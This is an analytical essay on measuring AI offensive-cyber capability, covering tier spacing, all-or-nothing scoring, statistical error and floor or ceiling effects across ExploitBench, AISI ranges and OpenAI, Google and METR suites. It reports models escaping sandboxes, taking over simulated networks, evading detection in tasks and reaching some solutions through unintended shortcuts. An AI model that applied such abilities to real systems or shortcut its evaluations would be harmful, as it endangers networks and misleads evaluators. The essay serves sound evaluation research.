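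Each model had three runs per bug, of up to 300 turns each, and Lee and Brumley credited a flag if the model earned it in any run. For four of the nine models, the table gives the number of bugs on which the model earned at least one flag in each tier.

| Tier | Flags | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 2 | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
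| Trigger the bug | 3 | 5 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Control memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Control memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Take over execution | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

If only the last flag counted, which requires running the attacker's own code, Mythos Preview would score 18 out of 41 and the other eight models would all score zero. (GPT-5.5 earned that flag on one bug when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool.) Yet those eight models differ widely on the lower tiers. Haiku 4.5 rarely triggered a bug, while Opus 4.7 triggered more than half of them and often gained some control inside the sandbox.

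But the gap remains even when models get partial credit. The eight other models gained control inside the sandbox in 54 combinations of model and bug, but escaped it in only two. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of 35 bugs. (Lee and Brumley put its escape rate close to 1, but they calculate it only over the bugs on which it did escape.) *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview, calls the step out of the sandbox a "capability cliff".

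A cliff of this kind could come from the models or from the spacing of the tiers, which are clearly not equally far apart in difficulty. Mythos Preview triggered 90% of the bugs, gained control inside the sandbox on 85%, escaped the sandbox on 51% and took over execution on 44%. On the logit scale, these drops are about 0.5, 1.7 and 0.3, so the largest is at the sandbox escape. GPT-5.5 also has its largest drop there, at about 2.2. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore stay below the sandbox escape tier for a long time and then pass the last two tiers in quick succession.

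The number of flags per tier adds to this. A model that achieves everything possible inside the sandbox has 9 of the 16 flags. Epoch AI's scoring gives all 16 to any run that ends in code execution, so a model that learns just to get past the sandbox could go from 56% to 100% on a partial-credit scale.

The number of turns needed to reach each tier is another measure of how far apart the tiers are. Lee and Brumley write that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but the averages they report rise by much less than that. Mythos Preview needed an average of 63 turns to earn its first flag in the lowest tier, 139 to gain control inside the sandbox and 206 to gain it outside. These averages include only successful runs, so they may understate the turns needed for harder bugs. Still, several tenfold increases in a row could hardly fit into 300 turns.

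This matters because Lee and Brumley use the tenfold figure to argue that the other models lack the necessary reasoning, not just the budget. Their finding that stalled runs did not cluster at the turn limit is better evidence for that conclusion.

Counting steps also requires knowing what the steps are. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported results for Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 11 successes out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the Institute intended.

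When a task has no planted route, evaluators have no ready-made list of steps for measuring how far a failed run got. But all-or-nothing scoring can't turn a tiny improvement into a jump this large. On a task with 32 equally difficult steps, the failure rate per step would have to fall from 9% to 0.7% to raise the completion rate from 5% to 80%.

Models that always succeed can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

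### When only the complete attack matters

All-or-nothing scoring is still appropriate for harms that require the whole chain of steps. Cheng and colleagues point out, for example, that triggering a bug shows that the bug is reachable, not that an attacker could use it to cause harm. If the concern is completed attacks, then the share of attacks completed is the right thing to measure, and a steep rise in it is a steep rise in danger, even if the average number of steps completed rose more gently.

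Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, defends exact-match scoring on similar grounds. He argues that for many tasks, such as arithmetic, people want the right answer and have little use for a nearly right one. Stanford's lecture slides *Emergent abilities 2* (2026) also express doubt that the capabilities people care about are generally smooth functions of the probability of each token.

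The slides note that sharp transitions are common in mathematics and give the example of cliques in random graphs. If one draws lines between pairs of points at random and gradually raises the probability of each line, the chance that some group of a given size is fully connected goes from near zero to near one over a narrow range of that probability. The group's appearance is real even though the probability of each line changes smoothly.

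This reply is right about what to measure, but it doesn't settle whether the rise could have been predicted. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and had once completed 28, which was good reason to expect complete attacks soon. The equal-steps calculation would even have predicted complete attacks in about one run in five already. The danger could therefore rise steeply and still be foreseen by someone counting completed steps.

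The warning is much less useful if one step is especially hard. In the example where step 18 is hard, the older model also averages 16 steps but almost never completes the attack, and its average doesn't indicate when a successor will get past that step. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine (2024), saying that the paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". To forecast complete attacks, evaluators would need success rates for the individual steps, especially the hardest ones.

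Whether only complete attacks matter also depends on who is attacking. The tests have a model work alone, but a criminal with some expertise could help it past the step where it gets stuck. In the example, a person who always completed step 18 for the older model would raise its completion rate from 1.5% to 73%. Help Net Security notes that the Institute did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

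Attackers can also try many targets. A model that completes 5% of its attacks would succeed at least once against 16 similar networks more than half the time, although defenders who notice the failed attempts might stop it sooner. Some partial attacks also do harm, for instance if the attacker steals passwords and sells them. For a skilled attacker with many targets, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps may be a better guide to the danger than its zero completed runs.

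## Tiers that lie close together in difficulty

All-or-nothing scoring can make the score on one tier rise steeply, but it doesn't explain why several tiers would rise together. Part of the reason may be that tier names rank tasks by difficulty without showing how much harder each tier is than the one below. "Apprentice", "practitioner" and "expert" tasks may be almost equally hard for an AI model, even though the names sound evenly spaced.

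### One gain on two ladders

In the Rasch model, the logit of success is ability minus difficulty, so the number of tiers a model jumps depends heavily on how far apart the tiers are in difficulty. Suppose ability rises from −2 to 3 between one tested AI model and the next, and all tasks within a tier are equally hard. One ladder has tiers at difficulties 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has them at 0, 3 and 6.

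| Ladder | Difficulty of the tier | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0 | 12% | 95% |
| Close | 0.5 | 8% | 92% |
| Close | 1 | 5% | 88% |
| Wide | 0 | 12% | 95% |
| Wide | 3 | 0.7% | 50% |
| Wide | 6 | 0.03% | 5% |

The newer model passes nearly everything its predecessor failed on the close ladder, but on the wide ladder it masters the lowest tier, solves half of the middle one and fails almost all of the top one. Two evaluators using different ladders could therefore test the same pair of models and disagree about whether the newer one had jumped from beginner to expert.

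If a tier counts as crossed once its pass rate goes from below 50% to 50% or more, and neighboring tiers are a distance s apart, a gain of g crosses about g/s tiers on average, as long as there are tiers left to cross. A gain of 5 would cross ten tiers spaced 0.5 apart, but the close ladder has only three, and a gain of 1.2 can cross them all. If ability rises from −0.1 to 1.1, the pass rates on the close ladder go from 48%, 35% and 25% to 75%, 65% and 52%.

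The number of tiers crossed is therefore a poor measure of how much a model improved. A gain of 5 multiplies the odds of success by about 150 on either ladder, however closely the tiers are spaced, which is a very large improvement even if the score changes on only one tier.

### One gain across OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI has tested successive models on more than a hundred public capture-the-flag challenges. Its in-house cybersecurity expert sorted the challenges by whether they require high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge and skill. OpenAI's system card for o1 (December 2024) reported scores for o1 and its predecessor, o1-preview. The card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini followed in April 2025. All the scores are pass@12.

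| Tier | o1-preview | o1 | o4-mini | o3 | Gain in logits, o1 to o3 | Gain in logits, o1-preview to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 50% | 46% | 80% | 89% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Collegiate | 25% | 13% | 55% | 68% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Professional | 16% | 13% | 41% | 59% | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Between o1 and o3, all three tiers went from below 50% to above it. The pass rate grew four and a half times at the professional level and not quite two times at the high-school level, but on the logit scale the two gains are about the same. If ability rose by 2.4 logits on every tier, o1's scores would become 90%, 62% and 62%, and o3 scored 89%, 68% and 59%. A single shift fits even better from o1-preview, where a rise of 2.0 predicts 88%, 71% and 58%, all within three points of o3's results.

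The same figures show how short this ladder is. For each of the four models, the logit of the high-school score exceeds that of the professional score by about 1.7, which is less than the improvement from o1 to o3. Most of that distance is between the high-school tier and the other two. The collegiate and professional tiers are at most 0.6 apart, and o1 scored the same on both. Task selection may be partly responsible, because OpenAI required every collegiate and professional challenge to involve at least two chained exploitation steps but relaxed this rule for high-school challenges.

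The three rises are best read as one gain measured three times, rather than as three separate breakthroughs. They still provide some information that a single tier would not, because a fluke, or a trick that works only on the easiest tasks, would be unlikely to move all three by similar amounts. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better use of tools and to the models' ability to use long attempts, both of which would help at any level of difficulty.

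### Whether the gain was large for its time

A common shift doesn't show whether the improvement was gradual, because an abrupt change in general ability would also raise all three tiers by the same number of logits. Calling the gain a trend break would require knowing how much improvement to expect in a little over four months, and this ladder's history is too short to show that. In its only earlier step, from o1-preview to o1, performance fell. OpenAI attributes that drop largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, so some of the rise from o1 to o3 may have reversed the earlier drop.

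The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the starting point. Ability on these tasks rose by about 0.54 logits per month from o1 in December 2024, but by about 0.28 per month from o1-preview in September 2024. The April date also doesn't show when the new ability arrived, since an early version of o3 was already running a web research product in February, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

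Evidence from outside the ladder suggests that the gain was somewhat larger than expected. METR tested early checkpoints of o3 on its own tasks and estimated a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half, which OpenAI said exceeded METR's projections from earlier trends. Because METR's tasks are not capture-the-flag challenges, this result supports a general improvement faster than the trend but does not show how unusual the cyber results were.

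### What tier averages and repeated attempts conceal

The Rasch calculation treats all tasks in a tier as equally hard. In a real tier they vary, which makes the average score move less than ability does on the logit scale. Suppose that half of a tier's tasks have difficulty −2 and the other half 2. If ability rises from 0 to 2, the average pass rate goes from 50% to 74%, a rise of only about 1 logit, or half the true gain. OpenAI's tiers could also differ in how much their tasks vary in difficulty, so equal shifts in their averages don't guarantee equal shifts on the tasks inside them.

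Pass@12 is a more serious complication. If every task in a tier had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, the high-school scores of 46% and 89% would correspond to about 5% and 17% per attempt, a gain of only 1.3 logits. The gains would be 2.1 logits for the collegiate tier and 1.9 for the professional tier. From o1-preview to o3, the gains for the three tiers, in the same order, would be 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7. On this assumption, the upper tiers improved somewhat more than the high-school tier, so the gains fit one common shift less closely.

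At the opposite extreme, a model either always or never solves a given task, so repeated attempts leave the original gains unchanged. The truth is almost certainly in between, as it was for o1 on Cybench. Under either assumption, the collegiate and professional tiers are close together in difficulty, and o3's gain over o1 is large enough for a model to cross both.

Differences of 0.4 between the tiers' gains may also be due to chance, so they are not worth explaining. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each tier has, but if one had about 30, a single extra success at the 13% level would raise its logit by nearly 0.3.

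The series also can't be extended to later models. Epoch AI separates the scores up to o3 from those of GPT-5 and its successors, because OpenAI changed the test's setup in between.

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, tested o3 for OpenAI on a different ladder, made up of the company's own challenges. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Four tasks are very few, but this pattern looks much more like a ladder with widely spaced tiers than one with tiers close together in difficulty. Whether o3 had "passed the professional level" therefore depended on which ladder's top tier was used.

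### Human time and difficulty for AI

Ratings of human skill are useful for spacing tiers only if tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian checked this for a closely related measure, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks.

METR's method assumes a straight line, so that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a curve:

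logit(p) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is again the ability of the individual AI model and t is the human time. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined segments that can flatten but never falls. All AI models share the same f, so it converts human time to AI difficulty. METR had earlier fitted a separate curve for each AI model, but these did not predict better than straight lines.

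A fuller version gives each task its own difficulty, equal to f(log₂ t) plus one deviation shared with its family of similar tasks and another specific to the task. The difficulty estimates therefore depend on which AI models solved each task as well as on how long people took. This version also accounts for the fact that repeated attempts tend to give the same result. If attempts were independent, METR's straight-line model would predict that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

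A flexible curve always fits the data used to draw it at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their two curves on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves and the line to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Both curves scored better on average than the line on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, although the difference was too uncertain to establish for most individual AI models.

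The fitted curve is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person half an hour was, on average, barely harder for AI models than one that takes a few minutes. Moving the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises by 0.5 between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by 3 between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. An ability gain of 0.5 would then take an AI model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but the next gain of 0.5 would take it only to about 44 minutes. The chart would show a large jump followed by a small one, although ability grew by the same amount each time.

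If a capability ladder had separate tiers for 5-minute, 10-minute and 25-minute tasks, the three tiers would be almost equally difficult. A slight improvement would take an AI model just short of that difficulty from failing all three to passing them. Nguyen and Fithian's results come from software tasks, so the range of 2 to 30 minutes may not carry over to cyber tasks. But they show that carefully sorting tasks by human effort doesn't guarantee usefully spaced tiers.

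They also assume that the human times are accurate. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, and errors in the times could make the curve look flatter than it is. This makes little difference when building a ladder, because tiers based on the recorded times would be close together whether or not those times are accurate.

The finding changes METR's chart of progress little. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability (the α values) to match METR's published time horizons, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. The straight-line assumption in effect smooths over the flat region, so the published horizons track ability well even where they are inaccurate as task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the curve could again be unusually flat or steep for tasks longer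 than the current ones, and a check that assumes a straight line would not detect it.

### A gap above the top tier

Tiers can also be too far apart. For example, a ladder's top tier might have difficulty 0 and a harder suite difficulty 8, with nothing between them, while ability rises by 2 from each model to the next.

| Ability | Old top tier | Harder suite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5% |
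| 7 | 99.9% | 27% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 73% |

The first step adds about four percentage points to each score, which evaluators could easily miss. The last step adds 46 points on the harder suite. Progress would seem to stall and then jump, although every step is the same size.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs used in Google DeepMind's cyber tests. They were sorted into difficulty tiers by expert judgment and by comparison with public tasks. The lowest tier, called "strawman", only checks that a model can follow basic instructions. Easy tasks involve common vulnerabilities in new settings, medium tasks take several steps, and hard tasks are challenging even for experienced practitioners.

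Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 2 of 2 strawman tasks, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The paper's evaluation section gives slightly different counts, with 4 easy tasks and 1 hard one solved. The drop from easy to medium is about 2.9 on the logit scale, or 1.8 with the alternative counts. Both figures are at least as large as the distance from the bottom of OpenAI's ladder to the top, although there were few tasks and the two companies allowed different numbers of attempts.

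Difficulty depended on the type of task as well as its tier. Rodriguez and colleagues report a 40% success rate on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These rates are 2.3 logits apart, about the same gap as between o1 and o3 on OpenAI's high-school tier. The researchers suggest that the operational security tasks depended less on long sequences of commands with perfect syntax. Small syntax errors, such as invented command options, often caused failure on tasks with many steps. A model that stopped making these errors could improve on several tiers without knowing anything new about security.

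By November 2025 the top tier was almost used up. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts concluded that it could probably have solved both in the intended way. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts, depending on the model and the challenge. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200.

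Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy and commissioned 13 harder ones from the same company. The old challenges mostly test single bottlenecks, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, while each new one simulates a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% on the top tier of the old suite but completed none of the new challenges.

A score of 0 out of 13 gives only a rough lower limit on the size of the gap. If the model's true success rate on the new suite were above about 21%, it would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 13. Taken at face value, the two scores imply that the suites are at least 3.7 logits apart, or at least about 2.4 if the two shortcuts don't count as solutions. Some of this distance may come from the new suite's all-or-nothing scoring.

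The gap mattered for Google's safety decision. Google's framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level, and Gemini 3 Pro's result on the hard tier put it above the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google concluded from the model's score of zero on the new suite that it was still below the dangerous level. But a score of zero doesn't show how far below, and a successor could have closed most of the remaining distance and still received the same two scores.

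Epoch AI identifies the new suite as Irregular's CyScenarioBench. In Epoch's June 2026 compilation, Claude Opus 4.8 completes 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. These models come from a different developer, so the step from 0% to 16.6% doesn't measure progress within the Gemini series. Still, the scores show that some models had crossed the gap within about seven months of Google's report.

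Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports another long flat period followed by a jump. On a private suite with three tiers, success on easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months. Success on hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late fall. If "near zero" means 2%, that is a gain of about 4.3 logits, enough to take another tier from 50% to 99%. The medium tier should then also have risen sharply, unless it was already close to its ceiling. Its steady improvement suggests that wide spacing between tiers may not fully explain the jump.

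But each point on Irregular's curves is an average over a different group of leading models, which ran with different supporting software. Irregular itself credits a mix of better reasoning, training data and tools.

### Measuring and filling the gaps

Evaluators can estimate the distance between two tiers only if some models score in the middle range on both. OpenAI's high-school and professional tiers meet this condition, which is why estimates based on four models were so similar. Evaluators can't estimate the distance between Google's old and new suites from Gemini 3 Pro alone, because one score is near the ceiling and the other is at the floor.

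One solution is to write tasks of intermediate difficulty and check their placement against the results. Irregular has since moved in this direction with *FrontierCyber*, a suite of attacks on real systems. The company estimates the difficulty of a challenge before each run and calibrates difficulty across a large set of challenges.

Another way to create closely spaced tiers is to make the same task easier by degrees. OpenAI did this with two simulated networks, giving models no help, a rough plan of the attack, or part of the code needed to carry it out. No model completed either network unaided or with the plan, including o3, which had solved 59% of the professional-level challenges. With the partial code, o3 and o4-mini often completed the harder network, while earlier models struggled even to use the code properly. The improvement therefore showed up only in the runs with partial code.

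## Few tasks, few runs, and scores at the floor or ceiling

Estimates of the distance between tiers are based on pass rates, which are also estimates. A pass rate depends on which tasks the evaluators happened to write and how the model's attempts happened to turn out. With few tasks or attempts, chance can move a tier's score by tens of percentage points. At 0% or 100%, the score no longer changes with ability.

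### Two sources of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks. A model has a true success rate on each task, and its results vary around that rate from run to run. If a test has n tasks and the model attempts each one K times, the variance of its average score is

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and W is the average variance of a single run. More runs per task shrink only the W term, whereas more tasks shrink both.

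In Miller's example, the true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table uses these values to compare three ways to allocate 100 runs. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the score.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 points |
| 1 | 100 | 29 points |

A hundred runs of one task measure the success rate on that task precisely, but the rate might be 80% on that task and 20% on another of the same kind. Ten runs of one task therefore give a standard error of 32 points, compared with 16 for ten tasks run once each. The joint US and UK suite of 2024 had only two expert tasks, so on these assumptions its expert score would have had a standard error of about 20 points even with unlimited runs.

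The choice of tasks can matter even more than in Miller's example. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, repeated runs could remove at most a third of the variance, compared with two-thirds in Miller's example.

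Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the opposite when comparing models with each other. Across more than 100,000 pairs, variation between runs usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. Models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard, so if both answer the same questions, much of the error from the choice of questions cancels out, while the variation between runs remains. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, notes that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

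This cancellation helps little with a jump from zero. If the older model fails every task in a tier, its results don't show which tasks are easier, so none of the uncertainty that the choice of tasks adds to the newer model's score cancels out.

### None in ten, then three in ten

On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs and Mythos Preview completed three. The usual error bar for a pass rate p̂ from n runs is

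p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For zero successes, this formula gives an error of zero, which would mean that ten failures prove success is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with between 3 and 100 questions and found that such 95% intervals contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. Even with 100 questions, they contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the results at random, also did badly on small tests.

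Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is calculated from p instead of p̂, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when p̂ is zero.

| Successes in ten runs | Usual 95% interval | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
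| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |

The Wilson intervals for zero and three successes overlap widely. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. If both models had the same success rate and three of the twenty runs succeeded, one model would get all three successes about 21% of the time (2 × 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18). This two-sided p-value of 0.21 is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The AI Security Institute reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed six runs out of ten. Comparing that with Opus 4.6's zero gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is good evidence that the later checkpoint has a higher success rate. Comparing it with the earlier checkpoint's three gives 0.37, so the two checkpoints might be equally good.

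A p-value of 0.21 is compatible with a real difference between the models. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is too cautious on small samples. Under the Bayesian method they recommend, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, there is about a 95% chance that the first Mythos checkpoint had a higher rate than Opus 4.6, though ten runs can't show how much higher.

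Chance can also hide real progress. If the true success rate rises from 5% to 30%, a comparison of ten runs per model will reach the 0.05 significance threshold only about 9% of the time. Conversely, if the rate rises only from 10% to 20%, there is an 11% chance that the older model will succeed in none of its ten runs and the newer model in three or more. A reader might then conclude that the older model lacked the ability altogether.

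Very hard tasks can partly make up for small samples. Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem, because luck could hardly explain it. Similarly, a model can't take over a simulated network by guessing, so a single complete run shows that Mythos Preview could do it, though not that Opus 4.6 couldn't. Wang adds that once there are some successes, such tests have to meet ordinary statistical standards, and recommends getting more information from each attempt than pass or fail.

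### Tasks that rise together

Miller's formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws. In practice, evaluators often write several variants of a task or base several tasks on the same piece of software. If a group has m tasks and ρ is the correlation between their results, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school math problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small math model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems gave only about as much information as 13 independent ones. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score about half the time.

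Looser groupings, such as coding tasks from the same software project, matter less. Those tasks had a correlation of only about 0.03 in Qiu's data, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Evaluators can estimate the correlation from earlier models' results and widen their intervals accordingly, which worked well for pass@1. For pass@16, the corrected intervals on the most concentrated test contained the true score only 76% of the time. Ladders that report pass@12, as OpenAI's does, could have the same problem.

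When the tasks in a tier depend on the same technique, the whole tier can rise at once. Suppose a tier has twelve tasks, the older model solves none of them, and its successor has a 50% chance of having learned each technique. If each task requires a different technique, the successor has about a 2% chance of solving ten or more. If all twelve require the same one, the chance is 50%, and the only possible scores are 0% and 100%. A rise to 100% would then be a real gain, but the successor would have learned only one new technique.

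ExploitBench may be an example. All 41 of its bugs are in the same JavaScript engine, so Mythos Preview may have needed far fewer than 21 separate skills to escape the sandbox on 21 of them.

METR (2026) found a clearer case in a review of its modeling assumptions. About 15% of its tasks are public, and when the reviewer left them out, Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks are about optimization, which Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at. The gain was probably real,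 but a few related tasks had a large effect on the overall time horizon.

METR's intervals account for such groupings because its bootstrap resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. The AI Security Institute describes resampling tasks and runs in its cyber suite but does not mention families. If some of its tasks are closely related, its intervals are too narrow.

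### Hidden progress at 0% and 100%

More runs reduce the error in a score, but they help much less when the score is at the top or bottom of its range. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms shows only that a heavier person weighs at least that much. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. Tier scores are censored at both ends, because 0% doesn't show how far a model is from solving the tasks and 100% doesn't show how much harder the tasks could have been.

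Suppose a tier has ten tasks of difficulty 0 and each model gets five runs per task. A model with ability −6 has an 88% chance of failing all 50 runs. A successor with ability −4 has more than seven times the odds of success on each run, but still has a 40% chance of failing all 50. Evaluators would often report 0% for both and see no progress.

If the next model succeeds in all 50 runs, the change is certainly large. A score of 0 out of 50 is hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 6%, and 50 out of 50 with one below about 94%. These limits are 5.6 logits apart, so ability probably rose by at least that much. But the scores set no upper limit on the rise, and part of it may have happened before the last model that scored zero, even though the chart shows all the visible progress in one step.

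Scores on the Zero Energy range went from floor to ceiling between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Its staff had spent five months building the network, and models solved it the first time the Institute used it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs, which puts its success rate on this network above about 74%, but the network is only one task.

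A small token budget can also leave scores at the floor. In the AI Security Institute's study of budgets, models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. But a smaller budget can keep scores below the ceiling. The Institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates cyber time horizons, partly because without a limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

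### Too few long tasks

Only six tasks in the Institute's suite take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time with the limit, and the sixth every time once the Institute removed the limit.

Estimating an 80% time horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing. Mythos Preview did not fail any of the longest tasks, so the data don't show where its success rate would begin to drop. The upper bound on its horizon is therefore very loose, and GPT-5.5's is loose for nearly the same reason. Repeating the same six tasks would help little. With each task counted once, the Wilson interval is 61% to 100% for six out of six and 44% to 97% for five out of six. These intervals overlap too much to establish which model is better at long tasks. The Institute adds that it has few measured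 human times for these six tasks.

METR's suite has the same problem with longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at the rate the AI Security Institute derives from METR's results, one doubling every 4.2 months.

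The other 223 tasks do little to narrow the interval. In the Rasch model, the information one run provides about ability is p(1 − p), which is greatest when the model succeeds half the time. A run on a task with a 98% success rate provides about a thirteenth as much. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) similarly assumes that a task distinguishes best between systems when its difficulty is close to their ability. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on METR's wide intervals, gives the example of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. Opus 4.6 succeeded at 98% of them, so they provide almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

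A few failures on short tasks can distort the estimate. When METR's reviewer changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Failures on short tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks, and there are too few long tasks to prevent this shift.

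Errors in the human times also tend to inflate the strongest models' time horizons. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because the extremes of noisy measurements tend to be exaggerated. The reviewer roughly estimates that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by around 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible. The correction hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. An uncorrected chart could therefore make the latest step look larger than it was.

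Adding long tasks makes estimates more precise. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the new mix of tasks changed the trend. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

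### Gains that recur in separate suites

Sampling error is a poor explanation for a very large gain. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs 969 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 30 points takes only about ten tasks, if the evaluators run each one many times. The formula is rough for so few tasks, and ten variants of one task would not be enough. Still, a rise of 50 points or more on several tiers of unrelated tasks is unlikely to be luck.

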